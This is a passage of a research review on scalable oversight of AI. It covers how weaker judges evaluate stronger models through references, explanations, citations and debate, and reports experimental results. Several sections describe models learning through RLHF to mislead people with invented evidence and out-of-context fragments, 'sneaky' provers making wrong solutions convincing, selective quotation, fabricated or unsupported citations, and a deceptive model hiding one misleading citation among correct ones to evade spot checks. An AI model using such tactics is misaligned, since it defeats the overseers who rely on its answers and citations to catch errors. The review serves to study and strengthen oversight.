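Giving a judge a fact helps only if the judge uses it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen judges deliberately wrong reference answers and told them to grade against the reference. One question asked who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference answer was Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan. An answer of "Bing Russell" should pass under these rules, but a judge rejected the reference as wrong and failed the answer.

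With correct references, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of answers to a set of science questions correctly. When the researchers replaced the references with random answers of the same type, its accuracy fell to 49.8%. When they used plausible wrong answers instead, its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. In most of its mistakes, GPT-4o rejected answers that matched the wrong reference.

The drop almost disappeared when the wrong reference matched the wrong answer the judge would have given, which suggests that the judges could follow the instructions when they had no reason to disagree. The drop was largest for well-known people and for facts that never change, where a judge's own beliefs are likely to be strongest. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced the drop on science questions with random references from 49 to 34 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased that drop to 66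 points, though it helped slightly when the wrong references were plausible.

Lee and colleagues conclude that larger judges are no less prone to this failure, but their results suggest that newer reasoning models are less prone to it. GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. On the science questions with random references, the ordinary version of Qwen3 30B lost 49 points, while a version trained to reason before answering lost 14.

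In these tests, a judge that overruled the reference was disobedient but factually right. Oversight more often needs a judge to give up a false belief when it sees a true document. More encouragingly, Krumdick and colleagues found that GPT-4o made good use of expert solutions on questions it had answered wrongly. But their altered solutions also misled judges, probably because the changes were subtle and the questions were hard. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, contradicted simple facts that the judges knew well. Judges seem to resist false claims about subjects they know and accept them about subjects they know little about. Such a poorly informed judge is therefore as easy to mislead with an unreliable source as it is to correct with a reliable one.

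### How much of the error is due to missing knowledge

The share of errors that disappear when a judge receives more information gives a rough estimate of the knowledge gap's effect. For instance, if balanced accuracy rises from 64.5% to 85.2%, the average error rate falls from 35.5% to 14.8%, a 58% reduction. In the table, the figures for worked solutions come from Krumdick and colleagues, and the rest from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. The calculation for worked solutions is only approximate because it treats the distance from perfect agreement as the error rate.

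| What the judge checked | What it received | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, mathematics and reasoning answers | Worked solution | 38–79% |
| Short factual answers | Background passage | 30–58% |
| Claims about a document | The document | 46–53% |
| News summaries | The article | 47% |
| Replies in a dialogue | Background material | 6% |
| Summaries of long documents | The document | 4% |

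The range for worked solutions covers five judges and two ways of grading. For short factual answers, the range depends on whether the judge without the passage saw the question.

The judge could have corrected some of these errors by thinking more, so they were not due to missing knowledge. The worked-solution experiment gives an idea of how many. When GPT-4o chose between two answers, writing its own answer first removed about 32% of its errors. An expert solution removed a further 40%, leaving 28%. Across all five judges and both ways of grading, expert solutions removed a further 27% to 57% of the errors beyond those removed by the judge's own answer. These figures overestimate the share of errors caused by missing knowledge, because the solutions also supplied reasoning that the judge could not do itself.

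Two other features of the experiments make the figures too low. A judge that needs both a fact and more careful reasoning will still be wrong after it receives the fact, so its error does not appear in the table. New information can also make some correct verdicts wrong while it corrects others, and the table shows only the net effect. Many of the wrong answers came from models no stronger than the judge, and a strong model's mistakes may depend on more obscure facts, which would raise the share due to knowledge, or on subtler reasoning, which would lower it.

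About half of a judge's errors on short factual questions are probably knowledge-bound, with a plausible range of 30% to 75%. The share is probably much higher for isolated, rarely mentioned facts, such as old lottery numbers or the opening date of a small station, because the judge has almost nothing to reason from. For professional questions that mix knowledge with calculation, the share is more likely around a third, though the evidence is consistent with anything from 10% to 50%. It is probably lower still for mathematics and code, where most of the evidence is in the answer, but no experiment here measures it separately. For claims about a document, around half of the errors come from not seeing the document, and an overseer can often fix that by showing it to the judge.

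These ranges are judgements based on a few experiments, not statistical confidence intervals. By these estimates, the second premise, that most wrong verdicts are knowledge-bound, is likely for obscure facts, uncertain for ordinary factual questions and doubtful for work that depends mainly on reasoning.

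## Experiments in which the strong model explains itself or cites sources

Outside experiments, nobody gives the judge the right document, so the missing information often has to come from the strong model. The model's explanation or citation helps an uninformed judge only if it includes something the judge can check, such as a deduction from accepted premises or a passage to read.

The support a strong model can offer for a claim depends on the kind of claim. A claim is derivable if it follows from information the judge already has, and documented if it appears in a source the judge can consult. Some claims are neither derivable nor documented.

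| Claim | Example | What an explanation can do | What a citation can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivable | The number of full years between two given dates | Set out steps the judge can follow | Little, because the judge already has the premises |
| Documented | The date a station opened, as printed in a timetable | Make the date sound likely | Let the judge read the date |
| Neither | A hunch that a piece of software will be hard to maintain | Describe the hunch | Point to how earlier hunches turned out |

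The same claim can belong in different rows for different judges. A judge who can't get to a distant archive can't use a timetable kept there to check a claim, and people who aren't lawyers may not understand a legal conclusion that a lawyer can derive from a statute. Some questions, like the combined version of the station question, need both a source and a deduction.

An explanation can help a judge even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. If a model guesses a result and then finds a sound proof of it, the judge can rely on the proof. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses "legibility" for reasoning that is clear and easy to check, and distinguishes it from an accurate account of what went on inside the model.

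### Training models to be checkable or convincing

A model's solutions can become harder to understand as the model becomes more accurate. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a large model only for right answers to grade-school mathematics problems, its solutions grew longer and eventually became unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

The researchers then added a much smaller model as a checker and gave the large model two roles. The large model was rewarded for convincing the checker, with correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong ones in the sneaky role. Before each new round, they trained a checker on solutions from all the earlier rounds, so it generally became harder to fool. Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although the training had used only the checker's verdicts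 and an answer key.

This legibility reduced accuracy, an effect known as the legibility tax. According to Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, the model trained to be checkable got about 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for one trained only for correctness. They tried to avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and another, the translator, rewrite the solution in a form that a small checker can follow while keeping the same answer. In their experiment, the solver was right on 57.0% of problems and the translated solutions on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the older method. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, and their models were small and already old.

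These experiments deal only with derivable claims. A grade-school math problem states all the numbers needed to solve it, and Kirchner and colleagues point out that their checker was less capable than the solver but had the same information. The checker still needed some minimum ability. The method worked when the checker was trained with a thousandth of the large model's compute, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth.

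Rewarding a model for convincing people, without checking whether it is right, can have the opposite effect. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually rewards a model according to a second model's prediction of what people would approve. The model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers in one task, and wrote programs in the other. People then had three minutes to judge each story answer and ten to judge each program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers.

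| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy barely changed. On story questions, the trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently, invented more convincing evidence and picked out misleading fragments of the story. On programming tasks, evaluators usually wrote a few simple tests, and the trained model produced faulty programs that passed them.

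For a while, researchers widely cited this result as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, then examined the code. In the story task, the reward model was given the question, the possible answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could not recognise a correct answer. The model being trained was given only a short piece of the story, which was not enough to settle the answer in about 86–88% of cases. Training therefore could not teach it to answer correctly.

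When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model, gave both models the full story and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not rerun the part with human evaluators. They accept that rewarding approval can encourage a model to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions.

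Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They said they had withheld the story from the task's reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long texts. This may or may not be realistic for RLHF, but it represents a judge with a knowledge gap fairly well, because a checker without the story can reward an argument only for how it sounds. The repair gave the story to the model that had to answer as well as to the reward model, so it does not isolate the effect of the checker's ignorance.

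### People and models as readers of explanations

In an early success for scalable oversight, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who could question an unreliable language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. The natural interpretation was that the people had learned to use the model's good information and discard the rest.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the transcripts and found a simpler explanation for part of the result. On questions of general and professional knowledge, people did best when they didn't talk to the model. They sent it an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. Harder questions may have prompted longer conversations, so the messages may not have lowered accuracy. But the pattern is consistent with people answering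 the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

That strategy can outscore both the person and the model without any checking. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions, and the model is right 60% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. The person would score 55% by guessing on the rest, or 76% by deferring to the model on them. The gain over the model's 60% comes entirely from facts that the person knows and the model doesn't. If a later model knows all of those facts too, the person contributes nothing, which is the situation scalable oversight has to deal with. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern on questions about unfamiliar stories, where people had little knowledge of their own to rely on.

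They then ran two experiments in which people had little relevant expertise. In the smaller one, 192 people asked GPT-3.5 about difficult two-option questions. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who used it were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they also read a short argument for each option.

In the main experiment, people had web access and much more time. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They read GPT-4's answer and explanation, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes, or roughly 1,700 hours in total. Half of them also received six guiding questions written by GPT-4. People with the guidance were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%. They would have been right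 75% of the time if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4.

The research helped people somewhat in judging GPT-4's answer, because their confidence in it rose more when it was right. But their confidence also rose, on average, when the answer was wrong. Many participants treated the lack of a contradiction as confirmation. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

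Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, and it is stronger evidence when the search was more likely to expose a wrong answer. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time, and 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 30% of its wrong answers and none of its right ones. A search that finds nothing should raise confidence from 75% to 81%. Average confidence in the wrong answers should still fall to about 57%, because it drops to zero for the 30% that are contradicted. The rise that Recchia and colleagues observed therefore suggests that people gave too much weight to searches that found nothing.

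The guidance probably failed because so little of it was useful. Experts reviewed the guidance for the 12 test questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly. Each set of guiding questions contained at least one that could have led a non-expert toward the right answer, but on average only 39% of a set could. Unlike a specialist, a judge who doesn't know the subject can't easily tell which ones to pursue. The experimenters had also rewritten many of the test questions so that nobody could find the answer by searching for the exact wording. Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple methods and two-option questions.

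Non-human judges also accept incomplete explanations. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) studied explanations of decisions made under fixed rules, such as those for public housing. One family in the test had too many assets and owned a suitable home, either of which disqualified it. A language model told the family only that its assets exceeded the limit. This explanation was true and cited the right regulation, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

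Arunkumar collected such explanations from 20 models and calculated from the rules whether changing the facts each one cited could reverse the decision. Three language models then judged the explanations. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, they gave 84–89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5. In random pairs of one explanation that offered a way to reverse the decision and one that didn't, the judges rated the first higher only 56–62% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing.

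The judges did much better when Arunkumar asked whether acting on the explanation would work. By the same measure, GPT-6 Luna reached 97% and Gemma-4-31B 92%, although the weakest judge reached only 67%. A judge can assess correctness from the reasons the explanation gives, but to predict the outcome it has to consider the reasons left out.

The better question worked because a judge with the rules and the facts of the case can work out whether the family would qualify. A judge can't use that kind of calculation to detect that an explanation of the station's opening date leaves something out.

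Overseers can also ask the explaining model for a complete account. Adding one instruction to name every rule behind the refusal improved the explanations of every open model that had much room for improvement. For the strongest commercial models, 92–99% of explanations could already lead to a different outcome. Even these models did worse when a refusal had four or more independent reasons, which left more room for a true but incomplete answer.

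### Whether cited sources exist and support the claim

A citation should help an overseer check a documented claim better than an explanation would. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced GopherCite, an early system for this purpose. It searched the web, wrote an answer and attached a passage from one of the results. While the model was writing a quotation, the software limited it to text that appeared word for word in the source, so it could not invent one.

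The quotations let people reject answers without knowing the facts. One question was what day the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match. GopherCite gave a date in March 1977 and quoted lines from the poem that contained no date. Reviewers marked the answer as plausible but unsupported. In the station example, a judge who has never seen the opening date could likewise reject 14 June if the model quoted a passage without a date.

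GopherCite gave plausible answers with adequate support to 80% of a set of short factual questions and 67% of a set of questions that needed longer explanations. When it declined to answer the third of questions it was least sure about, these figures rose to 90% and 80%. But supported answers were not always true. On a set of questions designed to invite common misconceptions, reviewers found 59% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22% were truthful and informative. Some of the quoted passages were metaphors, jokes or descriptions of a fictional world.

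Current research agents write long reports with many links but do not always quote the passage they rely on. A link is useful only if the page exists, concerns the right subject and supports the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues measured these three conditions for 14 models on 130 research questions in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026). The table gives results for four of the models.

| Model | Link opens | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
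|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A judge who opened a link and glanced at the page would nearly always find it on topic, but for three of these models, more than half the time the page would not support the claim. The claim might still be true, since a model can learn a fact in training and cite the wrong page for it, but the citation would give the judge no reason to believe the claim.

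More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the cited pages supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that the models mix up facts when combining information from many pages. Zhao and colleagues found that search helped a model answer hard questions, so extra searching might improve an answer while making its citations less reliable.

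The exact percentages depend on the method. A language model graded the citations, and the researchers checked between 50 and 100 of its verdicts by hand. They also treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, which could penalise a model for sentences it never meant to source. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which 78% of citations from OpenAI's research agent and 94% of those from Claude with search were supported. The existence of a gap between the cited page's subject and its content is therefore better established than the size of that gap, and newer models may cite more accurately.

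That work on reference hallucinations also found that 3–13% of the links cited by commercial systems were fabricated. A benchmark that checks support only for pages that exist overstates how often a reader can rely on a citation. For example, if 10% of a system's links are fabricated and 80% of the real pages support the claims, the system would score 80% on the benchmark, but only 72% of all its citations would support their claims.

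Citations can also disappear when an overseer asks for changes. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), OpenAI's research agent lost an average of about 11 citations and 7 supported claims per report when it revised. Another agent, Sonar, removed every citation from 68% of its reports after being told to reflect on them. An overseer who had checked the first draft would have to check the revision too.

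### How a true quotation can mislead

An accurate quotation from a real source can appear to support a claim and still leave the judge with a false belief. Suppose a railway history says that the directors set 14 June 1887 as the opening date for a station, and the next sentence says that they brought the opening forward to 14 May after local traders complained. If a model quoted only the first sentence, the quotation would be accurate, but the judge would accept the wrong date.

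A judge who reads the whole cited page will catch anything the model omitted from it, but will miss contrary evidence that is somewhere else, as when the model cites an old timetable that misprints an opening date. Suppose ten sources mention the opening, and eight give the correct date in May while two give June. A source picked at random by the judge will support May 80% of the time and June 20% of the time, so a source that supports the model's answer multiplies the odds that the answer is right by four. If the model picks the source, it can find support for either date every time, so the judge learns nothing from a supporting source, even if a random choice would have produced the same page.

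The value of a quotation as evidence depends partly on how hard it would have been to find one for a false claim. A model that can search the whole web will find some support for many false claims. Menick and colleagues reported in 2022 that GopherCite could select misleading evidence even from authoritative sources. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, fragments taken out of context misled people who had the full text of the story but only three minutes to look at it.

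To notice that a quotation was selected misleadingly, an overseer has to read the text around it and recognise when a source is joking, out of date or copied from another. To notice that relevant sources were left out, the overseer also needs a way to search that the strong model doesn't control and, as in Dye's analysis of experts who stay silent, some idea of what other records should exist. An overseer who doesn't know the fact in question will often lack this surrounding knowledge too.

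None of the recent studies of citations measures whether models select their sources fairly. Researchers can use a program to check whether a link works, and they can read the page to check whether it supports the claim. To test selection, they would have to collect the sources the model could have cited, decide what those sources show as a whole, and compare that with what the model presented. They could do this on a small scale by giving a model a fixed set of documents that disagree in known proportions.

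### Honest mistakes and questions with answer keys

Most of the models in these experiments made mistakes without any sustained aim to deceive. GPT-4 answered the questions about surgery and law as well as it could, and the research agents apparently lost track of which page contained which fact. Such mistakes are spread fairly widely, so checking a random sample of citations gives a reasonable estimate of a report's quality. But a deceptive model could mislead the judge about one particular claim and cite everything else correctly. If only one of a report's 100 citations were misleading, a judge who opened ten at random would have a 10% chance of finding it, and might then not notice the problem.

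Kirchner and colleagues came closest to testing deliberate deception, because they trained the sneaky role to make wrong solutions convincing, but they tried only a limited number of attacks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes a guarantee that holds against every strategy from an average error rate over a set of tasks. Experiments can measure the average, but a low average does not show that an untried strategy would fail.

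A judge can also score well with a poor understanding of the errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, note that most studies of oversight record only whether the judge reached the right verdict. A judge may reject a faulty proof because of a step that was sound, and the experiment counts this as a success, though there is less reason to expect the same judging to work on harder problems. Their collection of problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban marks the location of many of the errors or describes them, so researchers can check whether a judge found the real one. One part of the programming set consists of arguments that are correct about whether a program works but misidentify what is wrong.

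Like most oversight experiments, nearly all of these rely on an answer key, so they test claims that somebody could derive or look up. A model's hunch about software is different because nobody can grade it when the model offers it. Forecasts are easier to study because their outcomes eventually become known, and researchers could test whether a model's explanations help people tell its good forecasts from its bad ones. They couldn't do the same for judgements that events never settle, because they would have no outcomes to check the explanations against.

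## Experiments in which models debate before a weaker judge

A model that explains its own answer also chooses what the judge sees. In a debate, an opponent can quote a passage the first model left out or point to a step that doesn't follow. Experiments on whether this helps weaker judges have produced conflicting results, largely because the judges were missing different things. Some had not seen a text that the debaters could quote. Others had all the material but were worse at reasoning about it than the debaters, and some lacked specialist knowledge and had no source to consult.

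Most of these trials compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and has no opponent. The comparison can make debate look better than it is if researchers make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge that believes whatever the consultant says will then be right 50% of the time. If the consultant can choose its own answer, and chooses correctly 80% of the time, the same judge will be right 80% of the time. Researchers call this second arrangement open consultancy, and it is much harder to beat. The judge's accuracy without help also matters, because debate can beat a bad consultant without making the judge more accurate than it would be alone.

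### Hidden texts and checkable quotations

Several early trials, recounted in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), used QuALITY, a set of difficult questions about long texts. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue for opposing answers in one or two turns, and the judges did not become significantly more accurate. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate helped judges who couldn't see the text when the debaters were skilled people, but not when GPT-4 took their place. The same study also tested consultancies, in which a single consultant argues without an opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that many of the judges' errors in these consultancies arose because the human consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent can point out that evidence.

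Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got debate to work with language models as the debaters. They gave the debaters science fiction stories, typically about 7,000 tokens long, and asked questions about them with one right and one wrong answer. The judge saw the question, both answers and the arguments, but not the story. Debaters could quote from the story, and software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. Each debate could contain at most 900 words in total. The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer.

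| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% |

Debate closed more than 60% of the accuracy gap between a language model judge that knew nothing about the story and one that read all of it. For human judges, it appeared to close nearly all of the gap. But the 89% accuracy for people who read the whole story comes from an earlier study, and Khan and colleagues expected people to do better than that on the questions they had selected.

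The experiments also varied how persuasive the arguments were. A model wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model, which had not seen the story, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. This made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. Debaters were more convincing when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive. This fits the assumption behind the original debate proposal that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

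The judge's knowledge gap in this trial was unusually easy to close because the answers were about a work of fiction. The text determined what was true, so a verified quotation could not be outdated or misprinted, as one from a real railway timetable could be. The trial shows that two competing models can find the right passages in a document and present them to a judge who hasn't read it, but it does not show how well a judge would do if the models had no document to quote.

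### When the judge has the same material

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate also helps when the judge is simply a weaker model. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge had the same material as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones.

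Debate beat consultancy on every set, but Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy was a weak baseline because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped consistently only on the three sets where an article was hidden from the judge, and even there the judge did better if it could read the article itself. On the other sets, a judge only somewhat weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing. Adding turns or letting the judge reason step by step hardly changed the results.

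These six sets include both gaps in reasoning, as in school mathematics, and gaps in knowledge, as in college-level medicine, so the averages don't show which kind of gap debate failed to close.

Kenton and colleagues also let the strong model choose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, where it argued unopposed, judges were about as likely to believe the model when its answer was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made judges slightly less likely to accept right answers but much more likely to reject wrong ones. Debate would therefore be less likely than consultancy to reinforce a model's existing mistakes if developers used the judges' verdicts as rewards.

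### One critic and a visible answer

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, isolated the gap in reasoning more cleanly. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. One copy of the strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. Another copy, the critic, read the solution and said whether it agreed. The judge, a weaker model from the same developer, saw the whole problem and solution and decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the researchers ran an open consultancy with the same proposer and no critic.

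They scored the judges by macro-F1. The F1 score for wrong solutions combines the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejected with the share of its rejections that were justified, and it is low if either share is low. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for right solutions. A judge that accepts everything from a proposer that is right 60.8% of the time has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because it scores zero on wrong solutions.

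The table shows how many points debate added compared with consultancy. The balanced accuracy figures come from a later account by the same researchers, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*

| Debaters and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | +14.0 |
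| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | +13.1 |
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | +14.3 |
| gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | −0.7 |

For the large Qwen pairing, debate beat consultancy by only 7.3 points of macro-F1 when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, because the judge then did better in consultancy. In the three pairings that improved, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected about the same share of correct ones. The critic often gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which a program would fail.

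Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic had almost no advantage over a judge that saw only the solution. The strong model was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, so this generation–verification gap did not predict where debate would help.

For debate to help, the judge also had to check what the critic wrote. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. In the pairings that improved, it had done so in at least 91% of debates. The gpt-oss judge did its own work in 67–82% of consultancies but only 16–31% of debates, where it tended to summarise the critic's objection and accept it without checking. The study can't establish how much each condition matters because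 it had only five pairings, and both conditions were unmet in the same two.

Some of the successful judges may also have been deferring to the critic. In the later account, Elasky and colleagues report that the judge's recall in the large Qwen pairing (roughly, the share of solutions it classified correctly) was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. The critic's mistakes probably fell on harder problems, which would explain some of the difference. But the researchers suspect that the judge was mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion, despite instructions to check it. Deferring to a better-informed critic works well if the critic is honest, and this one was free to agree with the proposer and had no reason to mislead anyone. When a commenter objected that the method was a more elaborate grader and not adversarial debate, the researchers agreed that it was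 not adversarial.

Further rounds of argument did not help. In the pairings that improved, the judge gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether or not it saw the rebuttals. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second independent consultant did not help either, so the benefit did not come from extra computation alone.

The later account adds mathematics, where debate improved on consultancy in two of three pairings. For one of them, gpt-oss, debate did no better than showing the judge the solution with no argument. The judge's macro-F1 was 0.750 with the solution alone, 0.682 after consultancy and 0.746 after debate, so the consultant's advocacy had made the judge worse and the critic only reversed that loss. The gains in logic and code remain when debate is compared with the solution alone. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, scored 0.719 with the solution alone and 0.906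 after a debate.

### Specialist facts with no source to check

In these problems, a critic can prove its point from material the judge already has. Carro and colleagues tested debate on facts that cannot be proved this way. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the true statement was that American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it encouraged exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the opposing statements for three turns each, without giving the judge any verified source.

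The researchers asked people for their opinion before and after a debate or a consultancy. They arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy, which could be due to chance.

Debate improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but 42% of answers were still wrong. The 92 people gave 38 correct answers before the debate and 53 after it, and by a rough calculation, 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. Because the group began below 50%, people who abandoned a false belief and then guessed would also have improved. If everyone had tossed a coin after the debate, accuracy would have risen by nearly nine points, more than half of the actual gain. The consultancy group began at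 51% and could not have improved this way, so the two changes are not strictly comparable.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helped people by giving them information they lacked. This is plausible, and it fits the theoretical point that a debater can lead an ignorant judge to a related fact the judge already knows. For example, someone who has forgotten that supersonic airliners existed might remember Concorde when a debater mentions a crash in 2000. Most adults half-remember many such facts, and the debater arguing for the true answer can use more of them.

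The debater defending the true statement may also have argued better. Developers train models like Claude to be truthful, which may make them worse at arguing for false statements. The researchers worried that, without strict instructions, the debater assigned the false statement would drift toward the true one. If this difference in skill explains part of the gain, the gain would be smaller with debaters trained to win. The study didn't separate these explanations, and the researchers note that experts had not verified the statements.

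The table shows how the same kind of debate affected people and six of the language models when the researchers had not given the models any beliefs to act out.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
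| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes were statistically significant only for GPT-5.2 and Gemma. Most of the larger models could already answer most of the questions, so they had little room to improve. Gemma could answer fewer and, after reading a persuasive case for each side, did no better than chance. A debate can therefore lower a judge's accuracy as well as raise it, and a judge with weak recall of the facts may be especially likely to abandon correct answers.

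The same study tested the suggestion that a diverse jury would be harder to mislead. When the researchers combined the separate verdicts of groups of people and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not raise accuracy further. Panels of identical language models did slightly worse after discussion, and judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers had also given these judges different personas, so the benefit may not have come from differences in what the models knew.

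### When the experts settle it between themselves

A judge that can't follow an expert dispute might do better if the experts resolved it first. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on very difficult multiple-choice questions in science and other specialist subjects, selecting 620 cases where two strong models had given different answers and exactly one was right. In a debate, each model had to defend its original answer, whereas in disagreement resolution the models looked for the central point in dispute and could change their minds. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

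| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always trusting the better expert | 64.6% |

On average, the debates gave these judges no detectable help in deciding which expert to believe. The judges' accuracy seems to have more than doubled with debate, but the experts had already narrowed each question to two answers, one of which was right, so guessing between them would have scored 50%. Results for individual judges and question sets ranged from 33% to 69%.

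The judge contributed little to disagreement resolution's better score. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and in the researchers' main analysis the judge adopted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. When both experts settled on the wrong answer, the judge almost always accepted it, a problem Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. They assume that the experts are honest and accept that the method is as vulnerable as debate if they aren't. On this evidence, disagreement resolution helps strong models improve their own answers but leaves the weak judge as dependent on them as before. This dependence is probably why the method helped the weakest judges most. With one pair of experts, it beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judges but did about three points worse for stronger ones.

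### How large a gap debate can bridge

Several of these studies suggest that debate needs a judge with some ability of its own. Stronger judges did better with debate than with disagreement resolution, and Elasky and colleagues found no benefit for their smallest judge. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate between models works best when the gap between judge and debaters is moderate, because a judge near their level has little to learn from them and one far below it can't assess their arguments. Their human judges don't fit this pattern easily, since they improved even though they presumably knew far less about the topics than Claude did.

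Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure the effect of the gap in ability between overseer and model using Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games for every one lost. The researchers gave each model a rating for general ability, taken from a public chatbot ranking, and separate ratings for its skill as a debater and as a judge. On questions that invite common misconceptions, models with more general ability were better judges but not better debaters. This suggests that when oversight failed, the judge's weakness mattered more than the debaters' skill.

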